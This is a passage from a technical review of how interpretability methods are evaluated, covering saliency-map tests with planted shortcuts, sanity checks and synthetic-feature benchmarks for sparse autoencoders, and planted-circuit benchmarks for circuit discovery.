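| Normal network's map and the tag's location | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Tag network's and normal network's maps, for images without the tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that all four methods located the tag fairly well when the network relied on it. The second shows that they failed to locate blur, even though the researchers knew where it was. How badly they failed is uncertain, because an appendix to the paper gives much higher figures, from 0.49 to 0.92, for what appears to be the same comparison and doesn't explain the difference. Zhou and colleagues also found that methods did worse on some kinds of alteration than on others, so blur may be harder to find than a tag.

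The third row shows false alarms, in which networks ignored the tag but their maps matched its location almost as well as the maps of networks that relied on it. For dog photographs, the simple gradient maps matched the tag's location slightly better when the network ignored it (0.76) than when the network relied on it (0.71). A bright tag on such a map was therefore almost no evidence of whether the network used it. Because the tag has sharp edges, this is the same weakness that makes some saliency maps resemble an edge detector's output.

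In the last row, the engineer has only images without the tag. With Guided Backpropagation, the faulty network's map looks very similar to a normal network's. With the other methods, the two maps differ more, but the engineer has no normal network for comparison, and an odd pattern on a hand wouldn't lead the engineer to suspect a tag that isn't in the picture.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether people could detect the fault. They asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned some participants about possible shortcuts and not others. Besides SmoothGrad, they tried two other kinds of explanation. TCAV measures how sensitive a class is to a concept for which the user supplies examples, such as a collection of tagged images. Influence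 functions list the training images that most affected a prediction. These were the median ratings:

| Explanation | No warning, normal network | No warning, shortcut network | Warning, normal network | Warning, shortcut network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Participants clearly rejected the shortcut network only when they had both a warning and TCAV. Without a warning, participants who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the shortcut network a median rating of 3, compared with 4 for those who saw no explanation. The explanations may have made people more hesitant, but not enough to reject the network. One-point differences need caution, because participants who had a warning but no explanation rated the shortcut network higher than the other network.

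TCAV did well because it tests one concept at a time and someone had already thought to test for the tag. Adebayo and colleagues also tried a program that proposes concepts by cutting images into segments. It separated the tag from the rest of the image in only 25% of cases and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur. They advise using saliency maps to confirm a suspicion about a visible cue, on images that contain the cue and for the class it predicts, which is a much smaller role than discovering shortcuts.

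### Patterns in the maps that people miss

People may fail to find a shortcut because the attribution map contains no trace of it or because they can't see the trace. To separate these explanations, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replaced the person with a classifier. For each planted cue, they trained 100 shortcut networks and 100 normal ones on simple computer-drawn shapes. They trained the classifier on maps from 70 networks of each kind, then tested whether it could tell from a single map which kind of network had produced it, using the other 30 of each kind. The score is the classifier's accuracy, so 0.5 is chance.

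With integrated gradients, the classifier scored 0.72 to 0.83 on flat shapes and 0.99 to 1.00 on three-dimensional ones. On the three-dimensional shapes, it scored at least 0.98 even when the image came from an unrelated class and didn't contain the cue. Cardozo and colleagues report that people would see no obvious sign of a shortcut in these attribution maps.

They also criticise the similarity measure behind the 2022 results. In a simplified test, they replaced the maps with pure noise, and the measure still scored the noise 0.965 for matching the cue's true location, compared with 1.000 for an ideal map. Their classifier scored 0.512 on the noise. Adebayo and colleagues had reported that two random images normally have a similarity close to 0, so the measure seems to depend heavily on the images and how researchers prepare the maps. Comparing Adebayo and colleagues' figures within a dataset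 is safer than reading much into a single value.

The reply shows that saliency maps can contain more information than people get from them, which is another reason not to judge a method by how its maps look. It doesn't show that anyone could find an unknown shortcut this way, because the researchers trained the classifier on 140 networks they had already sorted and tested it on the same cue. An engineer with one suspicious network has no such collection and couldn't build one without first thinking of the cue to plant.

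### Two definitions of the right answer

Two benchmarks from 2026 show that researchers still define ground truth in different ways. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) defines it by what the model does. The importance of each part of the input is how much removing it lowers the model's output, the same calculation as the comprehensiveness score described earlier.

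Their images are silhouettes of artificial birds with six parts, such as a beak, wings and a tail. Some training images in the underlying dataset have parts missing, so a bird with a wing removed isn't unfamiliar to the model. The answer key stays valid even if the model is bad at its task, because it records what affected the output, whether or not it should have. The researchers extended the approach to tables of numbers and to time series, where their model often misclassified the birds.

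None of the nine methods tested was best throughout, though not all were tested on every kind of data. The ranking also depended on the measure used. On silhouettes, LIME came last for overlap with the true importance (0.29, where 1 is perfect) but first for separating important areas from random ones (0.93, where 0.5 is chance). On tabular data, simple gradients had an overlap of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for LIME.

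The result for tables is less impressive than it looks. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues measured each number's importance by lowering the number by one-hundredth of its range and recording the change in output. A gradient measures almost the same thing, so it was bound to do well. If they had set each number to zero instead, another method might have scored best. Their ground truth is a fact about the model, but it depends on the change they chose to make.

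In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) assume that the model relies on the object. They placed circles, squares and triangles, some filled and some empty, on backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Every class had the same mix of backgrounds, so the background couldn't help a network identify the shape. Since the networks were about 99% accurate, the researchers took the shape's pixels as the correct explanation.

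The benchmark's design prevents a network from relying on the background, but the network could still use only part of the shape, such as a corner. Suppose it relies on a quarter of the shape's pixels and a faithful map highlights exactly those. The benchmark scores a map by its cosine similarity to the whole shape, so this map would score the square root of 0.25, or 0.5. Method E, which always highlights the whole object, would score 1.0. If the network doesn't use the whole shape, the benchmark has the same bias as a radiologist's outline, even though Domeniconi and colleagues, who designed it, warn that users may reject a map for correctly showing a shortcut.

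Earlier studies mostly used planted ground truth to grade attribution methods. Domeniconi and colleagues also used it to grade the automatic scores that researchers rely on when they have no ground truth. Average Drop, a popular score, measures how much confidence the network loses when everything a map doesn't highlight is dimmed. A map that highlights the whole image gets a perfect score because nothing is dimmed. Of the scores they compared, Average Drop had the lowest correlation with ground truth, both on their shapes and on the artificial birds. The bird result is stronger evidence because the ground truth there comes partly from removing parts and observing the network.

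### Whether people and ground truth rank methods differently

None of these studies ranked the same methods by both agreement with people and ground truth, so the evidence that the two rankings differ is indirect.

Guided Backpropagation comes closest to a test case. Yona and Greenfeld describe its maps as more visually appealing than simple gradients, but not clearly better in any sense. It failed the 2018 randomisation tests. In the 2022 study it was the best of the four methods at highlighting a tag the network used, but it also gave the most false alarms. A method that highlights anything conspicuous would produce both results, and a laboratory that tested only networks with a visible shortcut would choose it.

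SmoothGrad's developers presented it as an improvement because its maps are less noisy and easier to read. Zhou and colleagues object that nobody has shown that a correct map should be smooth. In the 2022 results for known tags, SmoothGrad's maps were little or no closer to the truth than those from simple gradients, scoring 0.66 against 0.65 on hands, 0.49 against 0.51 on knees and 0.76 against 0.71 on dogs.

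González and colleagues' experiment is more direct. Which of two methods was better depended on whether the network behaved normally. But the experiment compared only those two methods, and it measured how well people predicted answers.

To test whether agreement with human intuition indicates faithfulness, researchers could rank attribution methods by agreement on ordinary networks, then check whether the same methods rank highest for faithfulness on a bird classifier that relies on a watermark. This would be more informative than measuring both agreement and faithfulness on the watermark network. If that network uses only the watermark, a faithful map can't match an outline of the bird, so the most faithful methods would have the lowest agreement by design.

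## Tests of feature dictionaries against random baselines and synthetic features

A sparse autoencoder is harder to check than a saliency map, which researchers can test by planting a watermark. The autoencoder turns a network's activity into a dictionary of tens of thousands of features, and nobody has a list of the features it should find. Researchers can instead apply the method where there is little to discover, such as a network with random weights, and see whether the scores fall. They can also build artificial activity from features they chose and count how many the autoencoder recovers.

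### Training the dictionary

At each token, an encoder computes the feature strengths *z* from the network's activity *h*, and a decoder rebuilds the activity from them:

*z* = ReLU(*A h* + *a*)

*ĥ* = *D z* + *b*

*A* and *D* are tables of numbers, *a* and *b* are lists of offsets, and ReLU again turns negative numbers into 0. Each column of *D* is the direction of one feature, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its strength. In a recipe on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, these directions start out random.

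The researcher runs text through the network, keeping its weights fixed, and trains the autoencoder to lower its loss. This loss is the reconstruction error plus λ times the total strength of the active features. Suppose λ is 0.1. One version of the autoencoder describes a token with two features, at strengths of 3 and 1, and leaves an error of 0.5. Its loss is 0.5 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.9. Another uses five features with a total strength of 7 and leaves an error of 0.3, so its loss is 0.3 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.0. Training favours the first, even though its reconstruction error is higher.

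Newer designs limit the number of active features directly. TopK keeps the *k* strongest features for each token and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more features than others. JumpReLU gives each feature a threshold it must exceed to activate.

The loss rewards reconstructing *h* accurately from a few dictionary features, without reference to people or meaning. Researchers hope that the network used the same features.

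### Scoring the label of one feature

People apply their expectations afterwards, when they judge whether the features are any good. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a typical version of the automated interpretability score. The following example uses an invented feature to show how the score works.

The researchers would first collect up to 15 passages on which the feature is most active. Suppose these include "the tenant owes two months' rent" and "her landlord kept the deposit". A language model reads them and writes a label, "renting a home". They then gather 100 new passages, 50 on which the feature is active to varying degrees and 50 random ones on which it is inactive. A second language model receives only the label and the new passages, and predicts which ones activate the feature.

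The score is the share of correct predictions, which *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) writes as

score = (1/*M*) Σ 1[prediction = truth]

where *M* is the number of passages and the bracket counts 1 for each correct prediction. If the judge says yes to 42 of the 50 active passages and to 2 of the 50 inactive ones, the score is (42 + 48) / 100 = 0.90. Guessing would give about 0.50.

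Suppose another feature is active on some rental disputes, some chess endgames and some recipes, and the network uses it to make certain next words less likely. If no short phrase describes all those passages, the judge can only guess, and the feature scores about 0.50, the same as noise. A feature that is active on the word "deposit" would score close to 1.00, even if the network did not use it.

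The procedure above is called detection. In a variant called fuzzing, the researcher marks certain tokens in each passage, and the judge decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that a rule could do this without seeing the label or the text. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, stores the results of many fuzzing tests. The code behind those tests marked more tokens in inactive passages than in active ones, with averages of 3.6 and 1.9 for one dictionary. A rule that counted the marks in each passage, given the number in inactive passages, scored 0.969, while the language models that had read the labels scored 0.838.

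Removing the clue did not change the score of the judge Chen tested, so he did not find that the language models were counting marks. He also tried simulation, in which a judge predicts the feature's activity at every token and the score is the correlation between predicted and real activity. On ordinary text without such clues, the correlation was 0.331 when the judge was given the real labels and 0.013 when it was given shuffled ones. Labels carry information about when features are active, but a high fuzzing score is weak evidence of this when a rule that ignores the label can score higher.

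### A network that has learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the idea behind randomisation tests for saliency maps. They trained sparse autoencoders on language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on four altered versions of each:

- a version with every weight replaced by a random number, drawn so that each table of weights kept its original average and spread
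- the same, except that the model kept its trained embeddings
- the model as it was before any training
- a control that kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token appeared

For each autoencoder, they scored the labels of 100 features by fuzzing. In the largest model, scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained ones, so the scores could distinguish the two in some cases.

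A random network can have readable features because text already has structure. The word "papers" usually enters the network as the same list of numbers, and random layers alter that list in a fairly consistent way. Heap and colleagues show why with a simplified layer. If the incoming activity is a sum of a few directions, *h* = *D z*, then a layer that multiplies it by a random table *W* produces

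*W h* = *W*(*D z*) = (*W D*) *z*

The random layer changes the directions from *D* to *W D* but leaves *z*, the record of which ones are active, the same. An autoencoder could recover *z* from the layer's output. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks make activity sparser than it was in the input. They leave open which effect matters more.

Their examples fit this account. In an untrained network, one feature was active on "papers" in passages about sandpaper, proofreading and vehicle documents. In a fully randomised network, another was active on "Stark" in the place name Starkville, the company name Stark Raving Solutions and the character name Tony Stark. The language model labelled the second feature as nouns for people or bodies with authority over something, which is a more abstract concept than the text supports.

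For the first feature, "the word *papers*" would be an accurate label and would deserve a high score. The score is misleading only when researchers treat it as evidence that the network learned a concept in training, because the words were in the text regardless of what the network did with them.

Heap and colleagues could tell the networks apart by measuring how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. If *p* is the share of the activity that falls on each token, the spread is

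−Σ *p* log₂ *p*

A feature that is active only on "papers" has a spread of 0, while one that divides its activity equally among eight words has a spread of 3. The average spread rose in later layers of trained networks but stayed low in randomised ones. Some features of the trained network had both a wide spread and a good label score, as a researcher would hope to see in a feature that represents an abstract concept. Averaging the label scores hides these features among thousands that respond to single words.

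Defenders of sparse autoencoders point to this difference. The forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers accepted the results as valid but thought the labelling procedure partly explained them. Heap and colleagues also acknowledge earlier work in which trained networks did better. In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues found that label scores distinguished trained one-layer networks from random ones, and a later study found far more meaningful structure in a trained chess network than in a random one. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs because its useful concepts, such as a knight fork, aren't necessarily rare, whereas most concepts in language are.

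These are good defences of the method, but the average label score still isn't evidence for it, which is all Heap and colleagues claim.

### Freezing part of the dictionary

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder. Most of their experiments used one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, with dictionaries of 73,728 features trained on 500 million tokens of web text. They compared fully trained dictionaries with three baselines:

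- The frozen decoder keeps each feature's direction at its random starting value, while the encoder learns when the feature should be active.
- The frozen encoder keeps the random pattern that determines when each feature responds, and learns only thresholds and directions.
- The soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move, but only within about 37 degrees of its random start (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8).

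In the reported results, the baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained dictionaries. On probing, where a classifier must detect a property such as positive sentiment from a single feature, the baselines scored 0.69 and the trained dictionaries 0.72. On causal editing, the baselines scored 0.73 and the trained dictionaries 0.72.

The causal editing test starts from a fact such as "Paris is in France". Researchers take some of the features active on "Paris" and set them to their values for "Tokyo". The model should then output Japan as the country for Paris but still output French as the language. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same.

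Nobody writes or reads a label in this test, so human language can't fully explain the poor separation between trained and random dictionaries. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that tens of thousands of random directions cover the space well enough for some combination to work. The procedure also learns which features to swap, so it may find a useful combination even in a poor dictionary.

The three pairs of figures make the baselines look stronger than they were, because each pair uses whichever baseline did best. These are the separate results for BatchTopK dictionaries:

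| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Only the soft-frozen dictionary matched the trained one on editing. The gap for the others is larger than it looks, because an edit that changed nothing would score 0 on the first half of the test and close to 1 on the second, for an average of about 0.5. One frozen dictionary for another model, Llama-3-8B, explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485. The trained dictionary in the table scored 0.22 above 0.5, while the frozen decoder scored only 0.05 above it. On Llama-3-8B and on a later layer of Gemma, even trained dictionaries scored between 0.51 and 0.53, so the editing test could hardly have distinguished trained dictionaries from frozen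 ones there.

The soft-frozen dictionary is also less random than its name suggests. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, but a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can reach 0.6 with a true feature, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a direction has practically no chance of matching a given feature exactly, but a partial match could be enough for editing. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which allows a similarity of about 0.31 with a true feature, the editing score fell only to 0.68, so even dictionaries that stayed close to their random start did well.

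The label scores also separated some baselines. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. A label describes only when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, so a dictionary with random directions and a trained encoder might well produce readable features.

The results show that good scores on these tests do not establish that a dictionary has found the network's own features. Training still helped, as fully trained dictionaries were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Korznikov and colleagues describe the work as "a critique of current evaluation methodology, not a verdict against SAEs". They suggest that anyone proposing a new design train the three baselines alongside it and report the gap on each test.

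Such gaps would still not show that a dictionary is worth using. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) used simpler methods to match the performance of autoencoders on tasks such as spotting spurious correlations and poor-quality data, though they don't rule out benefits elsewhere. A dictionary might, for example, suggest leads about a model's hidden goals that researchers then check by other means.

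### Recovering features that researchers made

For a test with ground truth, Korznikov and colleagues created 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and added about 20 of them together to make each piece of artificial activity. They gave the autoencoders every advantage, including a dictionary of exactly 3,200 features and the correct average number of active ones. They then compared each true direction *f* with the closest direction *d* in the dictionary:

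recovery = max cos(*f*, *d*)

When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK explained about two-thirds of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features, counting a similarity above 0.8 as recovery. When some features were much rarer than others, as researchers believe they are in real networks, all four designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered between 7% and 9%.

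Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. In this second dataset, the most common features were active on about 1 in 16 examples and the rarest on about 1 in 300,000. As a result, the top 9% of features account for nearly 60% of activity, so an autoencoder can explain most of the variance while missing most of the features. The missing features are likely to be the important ones for someone looking for a rarely used mechanism.

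An autoencoder can even rebuild the activity perfectly and still be wrong about the features. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, give an example with three true features, at strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, that share two activity values. The first feature sets the first value. The second and third push the other value in opposite directions, so the activity is

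*h* = (0.5, 1.0 − 0.8) = (0.5, 0.2)

Their autoencoder outputs strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. These rebuild *h* exactly, but the strongest true feature appears weaker than the first, and the third appears inactive. A penalty on total strength would favor this wrong answer, because its strengths add up to 0.7 while the true ones add up to 2.3. Under their assumptions, Cui and colleagues prove that autoencoders fully recover the true features when these are so rare that two are almost never active together, but they don't expect full recovery in general.

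Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger and more realistic test, *SynthSAEBench*, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features are arranged in hierarchies, so that a feature for "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is, and never together with another breed. Others tend to occur together. The researchers trained dictionaries of only 4,096 features, because real networks probably have more features than any dictionary can hold.

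One test on synthetic features scored how accurately each dictionary feature indicated when its closest true feature was active, penalising both false alarms and misses. The best autoencoder design scored about 0.88 out of 1. Probes trained on the same activity, with the correct answers supplied, averaged 0.974, so the activity contained information that the autoencoders failed to extract. The Matching Pursuit design rebuilt the activity most accurately but was poor at finding the true features.

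### Auditing the standard benchmarks

David Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026) then used this artificial data to check six measures from SAEBench. Chanin had helped to build SAEBench, the usual collection of tests for sparse autoencoders. He trained 35 dictionaries on the data and checked whether those closer to the truth got higher scores. He also built a perfect dictionary from the true features.

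Spurious Correlation Removal was one of the two measures that failed. It starts with a classifier that has learned a bias, for instance from data in which all the doctors are men. Researchers ablate the features most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. With the standard ten features ablated, the perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 ablated, the correlation between score and true quality was −0.64, so better dictionaries tended to get worse scores.

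Targeted Probe Perturbation uses several probes, such as one for each profession. Researchers ablate the features that most damage one probe and check whether the others still work. At the standard setting, its scores had a correlation of −0.03 with the dictionaries' true quality. When researchers ablated 500 features on real activity from Gemma, both measures fell as training went on, as though an untrained dictionary were better than a trained one.

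Probing did much better, with correlations from 0.48 to 0.87 on features common enough for the dictionaries to hold. But almost every dictionary scored above 0.99 on the easiest version, although their true quality varied widely.

Both failed measures work by ablation and need no labels, so replacing human judgement with an intervention doesn't guarantee a valid score. In this audit, Chanin could not test whether the automated interpretability score, the measure that depends most on human concepts, does any better against known features. A synthetic feature is a random direction with no text attached, so a language model has nothing to base a label on. He couldn't test causal editing either, because it needs a real language model to edit.

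He could check only whether the label score was repeatable. When he rescored the same dictionary with different random choices, the results varied so little that a difference of more than 0.016 was probably real. By that standard, the gap between 0.87 and 0.90 in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment would count as real, although their settings differed from his. The label score could not reliably distinguish four variants of a single design.

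Researchers could give synthetic features words by attaching each one to a set of passages. Some sets would have an obvious theme, and others would be arbitrary. Suppose 60% of the features had a theme and scored 0.95, while the other 40% scored 0.55. A perfect dictionary would average

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.79

A dictionary containing only the features with themes would average 0.95. These figures are invented, but whenever some true features are hard to describe, ranking dictionaries by average label score favours those that omit such features.

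### What the artificial data assume

In both sets of artificial data, every feature is a single direction, and each activation is a sum of a few of these directions. Sparse autoencoders are designed for this case. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore regard their benchmark as a minimum standard, since a design that fails under ideal conditions is unlikely to work on a real network. Korznikov and colleagues argue that adding realistic correlations between features would only make the features harder to recover.

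That is probably right on the whole, but real networks could be easier in some respects. The artificial directions are random, whereas training should tend to separate features that often occur together and would otherwise interfere. Nobody knows how many features a real network has or how closely they overlap, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they had to choose such settings without knowing this.

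The choices made in setting up a test affect which design looks best. TopK was far ahead on Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, but on real activity its frozen versions were again competitive with the trained one. Matryoshka, a design that must also rebuild the activity from only the first part of its dictionary, recovered features best in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests. It came last of four when Korznikov and colleagues ran it on the same benchmark with different settings and a different measure of recovery. Both studies found that good reconstruction can hide poor recovery, so that finding is much more reliable than any ranking of designs.

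Some features in real networks seem to fit the assumption, such as Claude's features for Texas, which researchers swapped for California's with the expected effect. Numbers fit it less well. The language models that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied represent numbers on circles, and a circle needs at least two directions. A sparse autoencoder could cover such a circle with several features, each active on one arc, such as numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6. Each feature would be easy to label and would score well, but the labels would not show the circle that the network uses to add.

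## Tests on planted circuits, and what human-designed circuits leave out

Artificial features test whether a method can find the properties a network represents, but not whether it can find how the network combines them. Researchers test circuit-finding methods by planting a whole computation in a transformer, so they know what each component does before the search begins.

### Compiling a program into a transformer

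*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into a transformer's weights without training. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose instructions correspond to the parts of a transformer. Elementwise instructions change each position in a text separately, as MLP layers do. Select-aggregate instructions choose some positions and average their values, as attention heads do.

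One of their programs reads a string of letters and reports, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are x. It has two steps:

is_x = 1 if the letter is x, otherwise 0

output = average of is_x over this position and all earlier ones

For the string "x a c x", the program gives:

| Letter | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Output | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

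Tracr determines which values each variable can take, assigns is_x to an MLP layer and the averaging to an attention head in the next layer, and fills in the weights. Each variable has its own direction in the network's activations. The network has 14 dimensions, 12 for the input and one each for is_x and the output. The circuit runs from the input through the MLP layer and the attention head to the output, and two other layers do nothing.

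Compiled networks differ from trained ones in that most of their weights are zero and no two features overlap, so a method could do well on them and still fail on trained networks. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating tests on compiled networks as "a minimum bar".

### Training a network to follow the program

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) made the test more realistic with 86 small transformers. For 85 of them, they trained a new network to carry out the same steps as a compiled program. The last follows a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit.

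Training the new network only to give the same outputs wouldn't be enough, because it could compute them differently from the program. Gupta and colleagues therefore also trained it to respond to activation patching as the program would. For example, if the program reads "x a c" but takes its is_x values from "c x a", its output changes from (1, 1/2, 1/3) to (0, 1/2, 1/3). They trained the new network to make the same change when the component assigned to is_x takes its activations from "c x a".

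An earlier version of this training never intervened on components outside the circuit, and some of them influenced the answer. Gupta and colleagues added a penalty for any change in the output when they swapped the activity of an outside component. They trained each of the 16 main networks until it passed both kinds of test on every validation example. The resulting weights looked much more like those of an ordinary trained network.

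When Gupta and colleagues set components outside the planted circuits to zero (zero ablation), instead of swapping in values from other inputs, some of those components affected the output. The researchers accept that the planted circuits may therefore not be a fully correct ground truth, but note that many in the field consider zero ablation unreliable.

### Scoring the search

A circuit-finding method scores or selects a network's edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes several common methods. ACDC removes edges one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output too much. EAP uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing each edge, for all edges at once, and EAP-IG averages those gradients over several steps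 between two inputs. Subnetwork Probing learns which components or edges to keep.

The usual measure of success is AUROC, roughly the probability that a random planted edge ranks above a random unplanted one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

On their 16 main networks, Gupta and colleagues found that ACDC was clearly better than the version of Subnetwork Probing that selects whole components. An earlier comparison, which covered fewer tasks and relied mostly on circuits that analysts had worked out by hand, found no significant difference. Plain EAP did badly, but this may be partly an effect of how the researchers planted the circuits. The planted networks had unusually small gradients, possibly because they had been trained to perfection.

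In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) reran the standard methods on 16 planted networks and also tested two new methods of their own. EAP-IG had the highest median AUROC, followed by the two new methods at 0.950 and 0.946.

These figures overstate the methods' accuracy because circuits contain so few of a network's edges (a median of 5.7% in this test). Suppose six of a network's 100 edges form the circuit. A method that ranks five wrong edges first and the six right ones next has an AUROC of 1 − 5/94, or about 0.95, but only one of its top six edges belongs to the circuit. When Tan and colleagues limited each circuit to the size of the planted one, the method with an AUROC of 0.946 had a median precision of 0.53 and found a median of 46% of the planted edges. ACDC and EAP did better on both measures despite slightly lower AUROCs.

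Subnetwork Probing preserved the network's behaviour better than this new method but was no better at finding the planted edges. Tan and colleagues point out that a circuit can preserve behaviour without containing those edges. This matters for ordinary models, where researchers usually choose circuits by how well they preserve behaviour.

### When the worse circuit scores higher

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the usual faithfulness score picks the better of two circuits of the same size. They used ten InterpBench networks and four tasks for which analysts had identified circuits in ordinary trained models. The tasks were choosing the indirect object, completing a range of years, completing Python documentation and predicting the letters of an acronym.

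To score a circuit, researchers replace the signals on every edge outside it and compare the resulting probabilities with the full model's. The main score is

*F* = −average over prompts of Σ *p*(model) × log [ *p*(model) / *p*(circuit) ]

where the sum covers all possible answers. It is the negative of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, so 0 is perfect and lower values are worse.

Geng and colleagues compared this score with a simpler measure of behaviour, *Q*. For most tasks, *Q* is how often the circuit gives the same answer as the full model on new prompts when signals from outside the circuit are taken from other prompts. They call a pair of circuits misranked if one has the higher *Q* and the other has the higher *F*.

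Some misranking is unavoidable because the two measures score different things. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.55 and "John" 0.45. One circuit gives them 0.49 and 0.51, so it answers "John", and its *F* is about −0.007. Another gives them 0.80 and 0.20, so it answers "Mary", as the model does, but its *F* is about −0.16. The first circuit scores better on *F* even though its answer is wrong.

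Geng and colleagues first made rival circuits by swapping some edges or heads of a known circuit for others, so no search method was involved. They then ran four search methods 30 times on each task and compared the circuits that each method returned. These are the percentages of pairs misranked on the four tasks with ordinary models, depending on what replaced the outside signals when calculating *F*:

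| Search method | Signals from other prompts | Average signals | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-based Subnetwork Probing | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

With signals from other prompts, the error rate therefore ranged from 13.2% to 24.4%, and on the planted networks from 2.5% to 16.2%. Most of these errors were between circuits that were almost equally good. In the misranked pairs from ordinary models, the circuit with the higher *F* had a *Q* only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points lower on average, which is one or two prompts out of the 100 tested.

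The mistakes were much worse when zeros replaced the outside signals. In one planted network, *F* ranked the wrong circuit higher in 71.7% of comparisons between the planted circuit and an edited version. On average, the wrong circuit matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often than the other. Since the planted circuit matched 99.9% of answers, *F* must have ranked a badly damaged circuit above the planted one in nearly all these mistakes. With signals from other prompts, worse circuits still sometimes outscored the planted ones, but they were never more than 0.4 points worse on *Q* on average.

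Geng and colleagues think the replacement signals cause many of the mistakes. The components inside a circuit still receive those signals, so a circuit can score well because it tolerates them. To test this, they selected 100 pairs that *F* had misranked on two separate sets of prompts. They restored the model's real signals on some of the outside edges, without changing either circuit, and checked whether the better circuit now scored higher. It did in 96 of the 100 pairs, and in 60 of those, restoring about 5% of the groups of edges was enough.

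The search tried up to 50 selections of edges per pair, which made success easier. However, each successful selection also had to work on new prompts. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that restored signals may give a circuit information it couldn't compute itself. The test is therefore good evidence that replacement signals contribute to the mistakes, but it doesn't provide a better score.

Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their study scores circuits by behaviour rather than mechanism. On nine of the ten planted networks, the circuits that EAP-IG found had a higher average *Q* than the planted circuit, and on the tenth they tied. Circuits of the same size with different *Q* must contain different edges, so this measure often ranks a circuit that is at least partly wrong above the true one.

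### Explaining what the components do

Once a method has found the right edges, someone still has to explain what each component does. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested whether language models could do this. Their benchmark covers 84 InterpBench circuits with 163 components. The agent receives the circuit and some example inputs and outputs. It examines each component, proposes a role, writes code to test the proposal by intervention, and tries again if the test fails.

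The agent then gives each component one of five labels. In the program that counts x's, the component that computes is_x is an "indicator" and the one that averages is an "aggregator". The agent also describes each component's role and the task as a whole. Two language models grade the descriptions against the original program, and the researchers keep the lower grade.

| Model running the agent | Correct labels | Component descriptions (out of 1) | Tasks described correctly |
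|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% |

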